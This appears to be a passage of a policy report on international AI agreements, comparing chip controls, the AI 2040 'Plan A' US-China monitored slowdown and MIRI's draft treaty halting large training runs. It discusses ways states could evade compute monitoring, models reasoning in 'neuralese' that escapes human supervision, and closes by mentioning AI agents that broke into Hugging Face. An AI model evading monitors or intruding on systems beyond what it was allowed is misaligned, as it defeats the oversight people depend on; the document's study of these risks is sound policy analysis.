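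Belfield is encouraged that the IAEA gained its powers step by step. According to the IAEA's glossary, its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only smaller reactors and research facilities. Agreements covering all peaceful nuclear material followed in 1971, and the Additional Protocol in 1997. An AI agency that gained powers this slowly would get its strongest ones decades after its members needed them.

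### Judging whether a model is dangerous

A government can dispute an inspector's finding that a model is too dangerous more easily than a finding that chips are missing, because the danger finding rests only on judgement and the government can answer with its own experts. If the inspector points to an empty rack, the government must produce the missing chips.

The testing of AI models leaves much room for dispute. In their 2025 review, Scholefield and colleagues called it immature. Changes to the wording of a test can significantly alter the results, and testers cannot anticipate every dangerous ability. The UK's safety institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A developer who wants to pass can also withhold the instructions that bring out a model's full abilities.

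Even a reliable test score may not show whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions is much easier than guiding a novice through making a weapon. Righetti would therefore design tests whose results nobody could reasonably dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with an AI system's help. Such a trial would make a finding more persuasive but would take time, so the treaty would have to say whether training stops until the results are in.

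Other supporters would make the developer prove that a model is safe, as nuclear regulators do with the builder of a power station. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the same principle to red lines for AI. It calls for definitions precise enough to test, and describes self-replication as easier to define than "power-seeking". It says the developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems would stay within the lines.

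That concession leaves red-line supporters with a hard choice. If regulators insisted on proof, they would block many of today's advanced models, and inspected development would become nearly a ban. If they accepted weaker evidence, governments would again be arguing about judgements.

A more workable reply is to use the countable evidence to catch cheating. An unannounced training run above the threshold is a breach whether or not the model is dangerous, and so is a missing chip or a room closed to inspectors. Inspectors could report these without settling any scientific dispute. But this does not help when a government openly declares a model, admits the inspectors and then rejects their conclusion that it is unsafe.

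### If China can make its own chips

Chip denial works only against a country that needs foreign chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, despite heavy investment, a home-grown supply chain was "years if not decades away" for countries shut out by export controls. That estimate is now two years old, and a complete home-grown supply chain is more than China needs. To carry on without the agreement, it only has to make enough chips, even if they are worse than the best foreign ones and use some imported components. Huawei already sells AI chips to Chinese data centres.

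The United States has also already imposed much of this penalty. It restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022 and has tightened the rules since, so China has less to lose from a finding of non-compliance. Belfield replies that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the controls of 2024 did not. So for China, the agreement works mainly by rewarding it for accepting inspection. That reward becomes less valuable as Chinese chips improve, and continued export controls give Chinese firms another reason to improve them.

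Belfield does not expect China to join the agency at first. Rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger over the export controls and American fears of espionage are all obstacles, so an agency made up of US allies seems more likely. Members would then have to rely solely on national intelligence to learn what China was building.

The threat is not much stronger against the United States, which designs most of the leading chips and would be one of the exporters. Taiwan and the Netherlands control production steps that American companies need. But East Asian suppliers depend on American protection, and Belfield doubts that they could replace it if the United States withdrew it.

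Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have no chip industry of their own, import many advanced chips and had no effective rules for frontier AI when the paper appeared. If either country offered its data centres to developers fleeing regulation, it could lose its supply of new chips. The Secure Chips Agreement could therefore keep additional countries from becoming havens for unregulated AI, even if it had little influence over the two leading powers.

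## A verified US–China slowdown: the Plan A proposal

Whereas Belfield expects an inspection agency to start without China, Plan A starts with a deal between the United States and China that lets each government see what the other's AI chips are doing. The plan comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that describes, year by year, how the two countries could delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen.

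The scenario assumes an unusually wise American government. Every other country behaves as it normally would and tries to cheat when it would benefit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. The deal is therefore meant to be one that a government would want to keep even if it expected its rival to cheat.

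### Finding and moving the chips

In the scenario, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it is losing control of AI. It proposes joint regulation because it fears that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone. China accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is behind and would benefit from enforced parity.

According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the plan begins with each country publicly declaring its AI chips. The whole world then stops training new models while the US and Chinese governments negotiate the rules for resuming training. Existing models keep serving customers. In the scenario, the halt happens in 2029 and lasts about six months.

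Both governments need to know that the declarations are complete. Alexander explains that most AI chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide, because the largest cover as much ground as a small city and use as much power as a power station produces. Investigators would trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. New chips are easier to trace because almost all the companies that design or make them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Auditors from both sides could therefore work in the factories and check that chips go only to licensed buyers.

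Each country then moves nearly all its chips, old and new, into licensed data centres that the other can inspect. Monitoring equipment there shows each government how the other is using its chips.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, say that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Alexander gives 98.5% as the share of existing chips that the team thinks governments could trace. Both figures are estimates, and no government has tried such a search. The difference of half a percentage point amounts to about 75,000 H100-equivalents of the world's stock in January 2026.

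Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would later add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion centre. They give no breakdown, and engineers have yet to finish the equipment, which Alexander thinks could be ready in one to two years. The figures are therefore best read as a claim that money would not be the main obstacle, which seems likely even if actual costs are several times higher.

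### What each government can see

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, divides data centres into two types. Inference data centres run only approved models. Anyone can send them requests, but only the model's answers may leave. R&D data centres train new models and run experiments. They are much more dangerous because a country could use them to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress keeps accelerating.

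Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would still own and operate their data centres, but several companies would share each research campus. American and Chinese monitoring devices would make sure that every company logs what it does. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some training data would go into a closed database that no person could read directly. Code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a second database. Members of the public could request anything in it, and every answer would be copied to a free public record. They could also rent chips on the campus and run their own experiments on half-trained models.

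Ordinary users would keep more privacy. A company could run a chatbot or a legal assistant without storing the conversations, as long as the model was behind the frontier. AI systems that design chip-making equipment or do research relevant to engineered pandemics would have to keep logs. AI systems that do AI research would run only on the research campuses.

Weights need protection because a thief who copies them gets the result of an enormous training run without owning the chips. The plan caps the data leaving a campus at about one megabyte a second, and guards search people for storage devices. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in less than twelve days. Alexander writes that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades, but even a twenty-year theft would have to involve about 630 terabytes. For smaller models,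 the protection would have to come from the rules around the cap. Users bid for the bandwidth, and everything they send out enters the public record, so a thief would need to disguise the stolen data as something innocent.

Under Plan A, the US and China each regulate their own companies and check each other's results through the monitoring devices and logs. There is no global regulator, but the two countries' rules must match on the main points, including which AI capabilities companies may develop and when, and which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Other countries join later and have little say over these rules. In return for following them, they get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

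### Why the plan keeps adding chips

From the early 2030s, the two countries raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same rate and on the same dates. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Very large numbers of these systems then work on making more advanced AI safe. If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

AI can improve through better algorithms or more compute. Plan A suppresses algorithmic progress and relies on more compute, because algorithms are harder to contain than data centres. A researcher can memorise an algorithm and carry it to a covert project.

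More compute also lets companies choose safer designs that are less efficient. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, so people can check it for signs of bad intent. A model that reasoned in long strings of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", might do the same work with less compute but would be harder to supervise. A company in a race has a reason to switch. Under the deal, both countries could ban neuralese and make up for the lost efficiency with extra chips. Plan A calls this kind of sacrifice a "safety tax".

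The drawback is that the chips would still be there if the deal collapsed. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses Plan A's own figures to show how much they would speed up an intelligence explosion. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

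Gan's follower, by comparison, needed more than eight months to overtake the leader after a year of pause. If Davidson's numbers are roughly right, a party that left Plan A in the mid-2030s could reach superintelligence before its rival's government had decided how to respond.

### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Plan A addresses this compute overhang by putting new chips where their owner can't defend them. After the deal, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China builds its new ones in Canada. Plan A calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

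If the deal broke down, American staff in Mongolia could not hold off the Chinese army, but they could destroy their data centres as they left to keep China from capturing them. Chinese staff in Canada would do the same. If either side hesitated to destroy its data centres, its rival would be close enough to attack them, and Davidson describes the arrangement mainly as a threat of such an attack. He adds that each country's chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other to keep working.

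One of the plan's authors argues that more distant sites would be worse. The two countries might fight over them, one might seize and hold them, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. An owner that knows it will lose its data centres anyway has less reason to fight, and if it destroys them itself, no bombing is needed.

Each country also keeps a smaller, agreed reserve of chips at home, which would not be destroyed. Plan A bases the shares on the balance before the deal. Davidson reports them as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest of the world. The reserves could also hold models that both sides consider safe, so that a breakdown would not leave everyone without useful AI.

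This protects against open breach and withdrawal much better than inspections alone can. In the deterrence formula, it raises *L*, because a state that leaves loses most of its compute. It also reduces *G*, because that state would have to race with roughly what it had before it signed.

The loss would fall unevenly, however. By 2040 in the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%, a ratio of about one to two. If both had to rely on their reserves, the ratio would be one to ten. This would give China a strong reason to keep the deal, but also a reason to hesitate before destroying American data centres, even if it caught the United States cheating.

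Davidson suggests that a careful defector might also prepare by secretly disabling the shut-off mechanism, copying its best models to another site and flying in troops to protect its data centres for the few days it needed. He would ban the owner from keeping any military forces near the data centres.

A third AI power would make it harder to place data centres so that breaches could be stopped. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could no longer stop a European breach by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and China could instead join Europe in breaking the agreement.

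Each side would also have to expose more than its data centres. A state that kept its chip factories could replace its lost chips, and one with billions of robots could quickly build new factories. The plan therefore confines chip factories and robots to special zones that the rival can also destroy. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy.

A government might use such a weapon for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, so China could gain by wrecking both countries' compute even if the United States had kept every promise. Each government would have to accept a definite new danger to escape one that many officials consider uncertain.

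### The price of openness

Plan A would publish almost all AI research, including the methods that make models more capable. Companies' secrets would then be available to a covert project too. The supplement compares this policy, which it calls total research transparency, with two more secretive ones.

Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a guarded campus, and the public sees only reports that both governments have approved. Researchers can still go home, and the authors expect most leaked ideas to get out through what they remember. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors inside for long periods and letting them send out almost nothing, perhaps only a periodic yes-or-no signal, so outsiders would have to trust the auditors completely.

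One of the plan's authors has estimated what each policy would give away and what it would let the outside world learn about safety:

| Policy | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress usable by covert projects | Safety-relevant information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
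| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from training compute. A thief can get the results of training compute only by stealing model weights. Under total research transparency, 67% of the progress from algorithms and data leaks, as does 10% of the progress from compute, for a total of about 38% (33.5% plus 5%). Some algorithmic progress stays secret even then, because it consists of large training datasets in the closed database.

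The author's table labels the first column as the fraction "defended", which must be a mistake. The supplement lists the same three numbers as fractions leaked. If they were fractions defended, the most secretive policy would leak about 43% of progress and the most open one only about 22%.

The supplement calls the algorithm figures "very rough" and says its authors are not security experts. The ranking is more believable than the numbers. If the 38% is about right, openness would give a covert project more than five times as much help as algorithmic security would. Gan's cheating follower already relied heavily on ideas that spread from the leader, so publishing them could shorten breakout time considerably. Plan A's main defence is to have few new algorithms to leak. Companies may still look for new ones, and Davidson points out that a defector could immediately use every published technique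 the agreement had banned.

Plan A accepts this drawback because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects. If research stays secret, the only experts who understand the newest systems work for the companies that government is trying to regulate. Publication would let academics and rival companies find mistakes. It would also make hiding a loyalty in a widely used model harder for a company or government. Companies would have less reason to race, since competitors could copy any new method at once.

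In the comments on AI Futures Project's launch post, one critic warned that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware, and wanted to make spreading such knowledge a crime. One of the plan's authors answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant argued that secrecy would not keep the algorithm from the two governments best able to run a covert project, because American and Chinese officials would learn it if they monitored each other's laboratories.

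Openness would also require the United States to give away more than China, because it leads in algorithms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Davidson, who is sympathetic to Plan A overall, worries that China would be much better placed to win a race if the deal failed. The supplement predicts opposition from leading companies and much of the US executive branch, and acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them in public.

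### The case for Plan A

Plan A would judge a slowdown by how much safety research gets done during it, and on which systems, whereas supporters of a simple pause tend to judge a pause by how many years it lasts. Ten years spent studying today's models might be of little use if the next generation works differently. Five years with more capable AI systems as research assistants might achieve more.

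One author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well. The same author gives 50% for ten years of uniform compute limits with no exception for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. Kokotajlo is more cautious, giving roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. These are personal judgements, and the gap between two people who worked on the same plan shows that the evidence constrains them only loosely.

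The plan also gives governments economic reasons to stay in the agreement. In the scenario, the world economy roughly doubles every year and companies continue to sell AI. A government that cheats risks losing this income. As with inspected development, this makes cheating easier to deter, provided that the AI systems in use really are safe.

Permanent restraint also has problems. Alexander fears that the deal will collapse if it continues for many decades, and one co-author puts the chance of collapse or serious decay within ten years at about 50%. A longer deal would also give a covert project more time to succeed, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous models. Plan A is meant to use the time before any of this happens.

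Plan A estimates only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt its proposal or something like it. Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States first slow its own AI companies, for example by requiring them to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research. It could then invite China to do the same. He argues that this first step would slow China too, because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress.

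### Officials must still judge the evidence

If monitoring equipment showed that a data centre had done more computing than its operator reported, somebody would have to decide whether the cause was an accounting error or a covert project. Somebody would also have to decide whether a developer's safety case, its argument that a system is safe enough to build or use, was convincing.

Plan A describes how to collect evidence in much more detail than how to settle disagreements over it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan only half of a deal because it has no actual decision procedures. For example, US regulators might accept an American company's safety case for training a more capable model while Chinese regulators reject it. If both have read the same logs, more transparency won't resolve the dispute.

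Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries spied on each other, but their staffs were in constant contact and worked out the details together. Under the deal, hundreds of American and Chinese officials would talk continually about AI. That would help them clear up honest mistakes, but it would not decide which government gives way when they disagree.

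If the two governments disagree about raising the capability limit, the obvious rule is to keep it unchanged until both agree. Deadlock would then be fairly safe, although it would give an impatient government a reason to leave the agreement. Requiring both to agree before acting would be dangerous in a dispute over cheating, because any cheating could continue during the delay. The accused government would also have a strong incentive to call the evidence ambiguous.

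Public logs would help somewhat, because a cheat can study the habits of a small team of auditors but can't predict what thousands of outside researchers will look for. Those researchers could not order anyone to shut down a data centre, but they could make a false denial embarrassing and show a worried government that an alarming reading had an innocent cause.

### A larger stock is harder to verify

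As the number of chips grows, a smaller share of them is enough for a dangerous project. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. To rule out any secret project larger than 500,000 H100-equivalents, the two governments would have to account for 99.75% of the total. If the stock grew a hundredfold, to 20 billion, they would have to account for 99.9975%. A 1% gap would then amount to 200 million H100-equivalents, as many as the whole world had at the start of 2029.

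The number of hidden chips need not grow this way. If auditors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, the chips missed in the first count will stay roughly constant in number and become obsolete. One co-author's median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort could divert about 0.5% of world compute before the deal. The burden falls mainly on monitoring declared compute. A state could cheat without smuggling any chips if it could make one declared chip in 40,000 do forbidden training while the monitors believed it was processing customers' queries. The monitoring equipment would have to become more reliable every year, and both sides would have to trust it at an untested scale.

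Davidson would begin the other way round, by stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through software. This would keep the stock of chips small enough to count and make a sudden race slower. But Plan A prefers chips because new algorithms can leak to covert projects and may produce AI that is harder to supervise, and Davidson's approach would bring back that problem. He isn't sure which approach is safer. He would start with software because a mistake would be easier to correct. Governments could add chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres and factories they had already built.

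## Treaties that halt frontier training

Plan A would halt training for only about six months. Other proposals would ban the largest training runs until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed version, a draft of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

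Scher and colleagues expect companies to be able to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, meaning make it reliably act in human interests. They argue that regulators could not license it safely because regulators don't know how to align it either. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, but accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one.

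People could go on using existing models. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would not have to test for that ability, because anyone who breaks the training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

### The training limits

The draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the coalition. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and let officials examine the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list. Officials can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model's abilities worry them. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

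A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which means further training of a model after its main training run. This limit targets models that existed before the agreement. Developers have published the weights of many such models, so governments can't stop people from using them but may be able to stop large modifications.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. It is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the limit is cautious because it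 is uncertain how much compute a dangerous model needs.

The head of the coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

### What sixteen chips can do

Each member must put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents at a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Smaller clusters can stay where they are without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster.

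At the speed used earlier for Grok 4, each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵. The time they need to reach each limit is

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, assuming that the owner uses faster 8-bit arithmetic and gets half the chips' peak speed.

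The cluster limit therefore slows training runs. A small private cluster could still pass 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks, so the limit can't prevent an unreported run in the range that inspectors are supposed to monitor. But a run above 10²⁴ FLOP would take years, and the violator would have to keep it secret while the chips aged. Training a model as large as Grok 4 would take about 2,500 years.

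The 10²³ limit on post-training is much easier to exceed. The same 16 chips would reach it in about six months, or 73 days on the faster assumption. Someone could download a powerful public model and modify it beyond the legal limit within a year, using hardware that no inspector routinely visits.

Larger clusters reach the limits much sooner, so an appendix to the draft has governments find those clusters first. The table lists the appendix's deadlines beside the training times, calculated at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip.

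| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 290 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |

Some clusters could finish a 10²⁴ run before they have to be registered. A cluster of 9,000 chips need not be on the register until day 10 but could finish one in just over three days. A cluster of 99 chips could finish two before its deadline at the end of the second year. The main text is stricter than the appendix and gives members 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. That deadline would fall before the 99-chip cluster could finish a run, though Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find.

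The limit also depends on small clusters staying separate. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, working together efficiently, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owners have connected them to work on the same task.

### Finding chips and controlling new ones

Owners must report their clusters, and governments check the reports against several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers and interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. Satellites can help detect the largest sites, which need heavy power lines and give off a lot of heat. An owner could disguise a data centre as a plant that uses as much power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter.

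Large data centres would stay in place under their present owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them over the internet, much as cloud customers already do. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certify that it has been destroyed, so a state couldn't hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

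Officials monitor new chips from the factory onward, including the memory, the processor and the final assembly. A factory they can't monitor must stop making AI chips. The coalition can also limit annual production, whereas Plan A keeps adding chips.

Members could normally buy chips from one another. They would need the joint consent of the United States and China to buy the machines that make chips, because a factory could supply a former member long after it left the agreement, while a chip is useful for only a few years. Sellers would normally have to refuse orders from non-members.

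At declared sites, monitors continuously check that the chips are running permitted work. If they can't tell whether the work is permitted, the operator must switch the chips off. This gives the owner a reason to help the monitors, since the owner loses the use of the chips when they are unsure.

### Restrictions on research

Limits on compute don't stop researchers from finding ways to do more with it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, the coalition would have to reduce the 16-chip limit to a single chip within about two and a half years to keep the same protection. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind current language models, did by an estimated factor of 7.2.

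The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would bring general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training outside monitored sites or getting around the compute limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip design is on the list partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal.

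A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing, as well as projects divided among countries. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each government would have to stop the part of the work in its own country.

An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was broader. It covered any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The newer text would restrict fewer researchers, but officials would have to decide what counts as a "significant" or "dramatic" improvement.

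To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who have worked on restricted subjects, while each researcher's own government watches for misconduct. They could also track where these researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Officials could inspect the code used in legal training runs, where an unfamiliar technique would probably mean that somebody had done restricted research. They could also test the finished models. A model that performed much better than its compute should allow would suggest that algorithms had improved despite the ban.

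### Inspections, informants and force

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions, but in an emergency the body's head can tighten limits for up to 30 days without their approval. The two countries also do their own verification, and the technical body must share everything it learns with them.

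Any member can request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about a suspected site. Once the Council agrees, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles that leave the site in the meantime. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

The consensus rule lets either power block an inspection on its own territory. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, allowed a fifteen-member council to approve an inspection by majority vote.

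The procedure is fast if nobody blocks it. A member that first asks for an explanation might wait five days for the answer and another 24 hours for access. In those six days, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is twice the legal limit but less than 0.5% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Inspectors could therefore arrive in time to stop a training run on Grok 4's scale if they learned of the site early enough.

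Employees, suppliers, officials and researchers could report violations to the technical body, anonymously if they wished. Members would have to offer asylum to informants and their families, and secrecy clauses in employment contracts would not bind informants. Punishing an informant would break the agreement. Scher and colleagues hope that people in a secret project would be frightened enough of superintelligence to report it. They leave out cash rewards, which a government might see as paying its citizens to betray it.

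If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. A member with credible evidence can also act alone, without first asking the Council. It should normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail or there is no time for them, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre.

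The draft calls these steps "protective actions" and allows them against members and non-members. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured response, and the Council reviews whether each action was necessary and proportionate.

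A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or destroy its covered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. This would greatly reduce what a state gains by leaving openly, provided that it still follows the exit rules after deciding to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Their text also allows protective actions against former members.

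### Simpler versions

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same 10²⁴ limit but has much weaker monitoring. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips, then negotiate over independent inspections and an agency to enforce the treaty. Until those talks succeeded, members would have to trust each other's reports or rely on national intelligence.

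Miotti's treaty would also ban the possession and use of models above the limit, which MIRI's draft permits. This would address the dangers of inference, but a ban on possession would be very hard to verify because anyone can copy a published model onto ordinary storage. The treaty lists no penalties, and a state could leave after six months' notice and keep its chips.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants every UN member to sign a treaty and wants an agency like the IAEA to approve new training runs and model releases. Its October 2024 proposal covers models that are trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, have more than a trillion parameters, or are expected by their developers to be more capable than GPT-4. Inspectors could measure compute and count parameters, but expected capability would be much easier to dispute because developers would have to predict what a model could do before they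 trained it.

PauseAI lists many ways to detect forbidden training runs, including energy monitoring, financial intelligence and visits to chip factories, but no sanctions for a government that allows one. Of the three, only MIRI's draft describes what members may do to a state that continues training despite the ban.

### The case for a ban on large runs

A training ban avoids much of the dispute over whether a model is dangerous, because officials only have to establish whether somebody trained a model and how much compute they used. A compute limit is cruder than a capability limit, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

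Large training runs are also physically distinctive because, with the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data during training than during inference. Operators could therefore connect chips with slow cables, leaving the chips able to answer customers' questions but poorly suited to training.

The draft still leaves officials to decide which medium-sized runs look safe, which projects deserve an exception and which research to ban. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI from dangerous AI. But a government that wanted to train another Grok 4 could not legally present it as a borderline case.

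The other main argument is for halting training early, before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run. Inspectors can then concentrate on preventing new training and largely leave inference alone. Once such a model exists, they also have to know how people are using it. Counting operations would no longer be enough, because the same chips could be used to write advertisements or to design a better AI system.

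Supporters of Plan A would keep training more capable models to help with safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the safety problem, and that systems strong enough may be too dangerous to trust. The disagreement is more about AI than about treaties, because it depends on whether moderately capable systems can do useful safety research under human control. If so, a long halt would give up valuable help; otherwise, Plan A would use its pause to build the systems it was meant to delay.

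Governments also give up more under a halt than under inspected development, because they forgo new models, and the United States would lose its technological lead. If a government that wanted new models valued a joint pause at, say, 2.0 instead of Gan's 2.5, the gain from cheating would rise from 0.7 to 1.2 and the loss if caught would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. The chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to about 55%. A halt may be easier to monitor, but governments have more reason to violate it.

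Scher and colleagues propose keeping existing chips in use, which makes the agreement less costly but shortens breakout time. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if members destroyed their chips and chip factories. They think good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules make that destruction unnecessary.

### The research ban would intrude on thousands of people

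Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend top AI conferences, and the main chip companies have about a million employees. Even if officials questioned only the first group, thousands of people who had broken no law would have foreign governments asking about their work and following their careers. A government could also use such a system to watch scientists it disliked.

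Even intrusive monitoring might not reveal the most worrying research. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI. A state could also hide a small team inside a military laboratory and tell its members what to say in interviews.

They reply that restricting research would intrude on far fewer people than monitoring home computers, which governments would eventually have to do if algorithms kept improving. They add that only hundreds of people may be essential to frontier AI. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publishing restricted work could slow progress a good deal even if it didn't catch every violator.

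That reply is convincing for companies and universities, where progress depends on open hiring, shared results and large budgets. It is weaker for a secret state project, whose staff have their government's permission and protection. The compute limits would still help, because researchers usually have to test a new method on a large model to find out whether it works at that scale. The limits would help least against a method that needs very little compute.

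Methods for verifying research bans are still at an early stage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a MIRI workshop paper, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code. According to the paper, some are not ready for use and others might prove undesirable on closer study. Until someone tests them, the research ban is best seen as a way to slow open progress, and it is much less likely to expose a government determined to evade it.

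### It may be too late to stop early

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and by July 2026 the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were worried about automated AI research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trained, so a ban on new training would not have stopped them.

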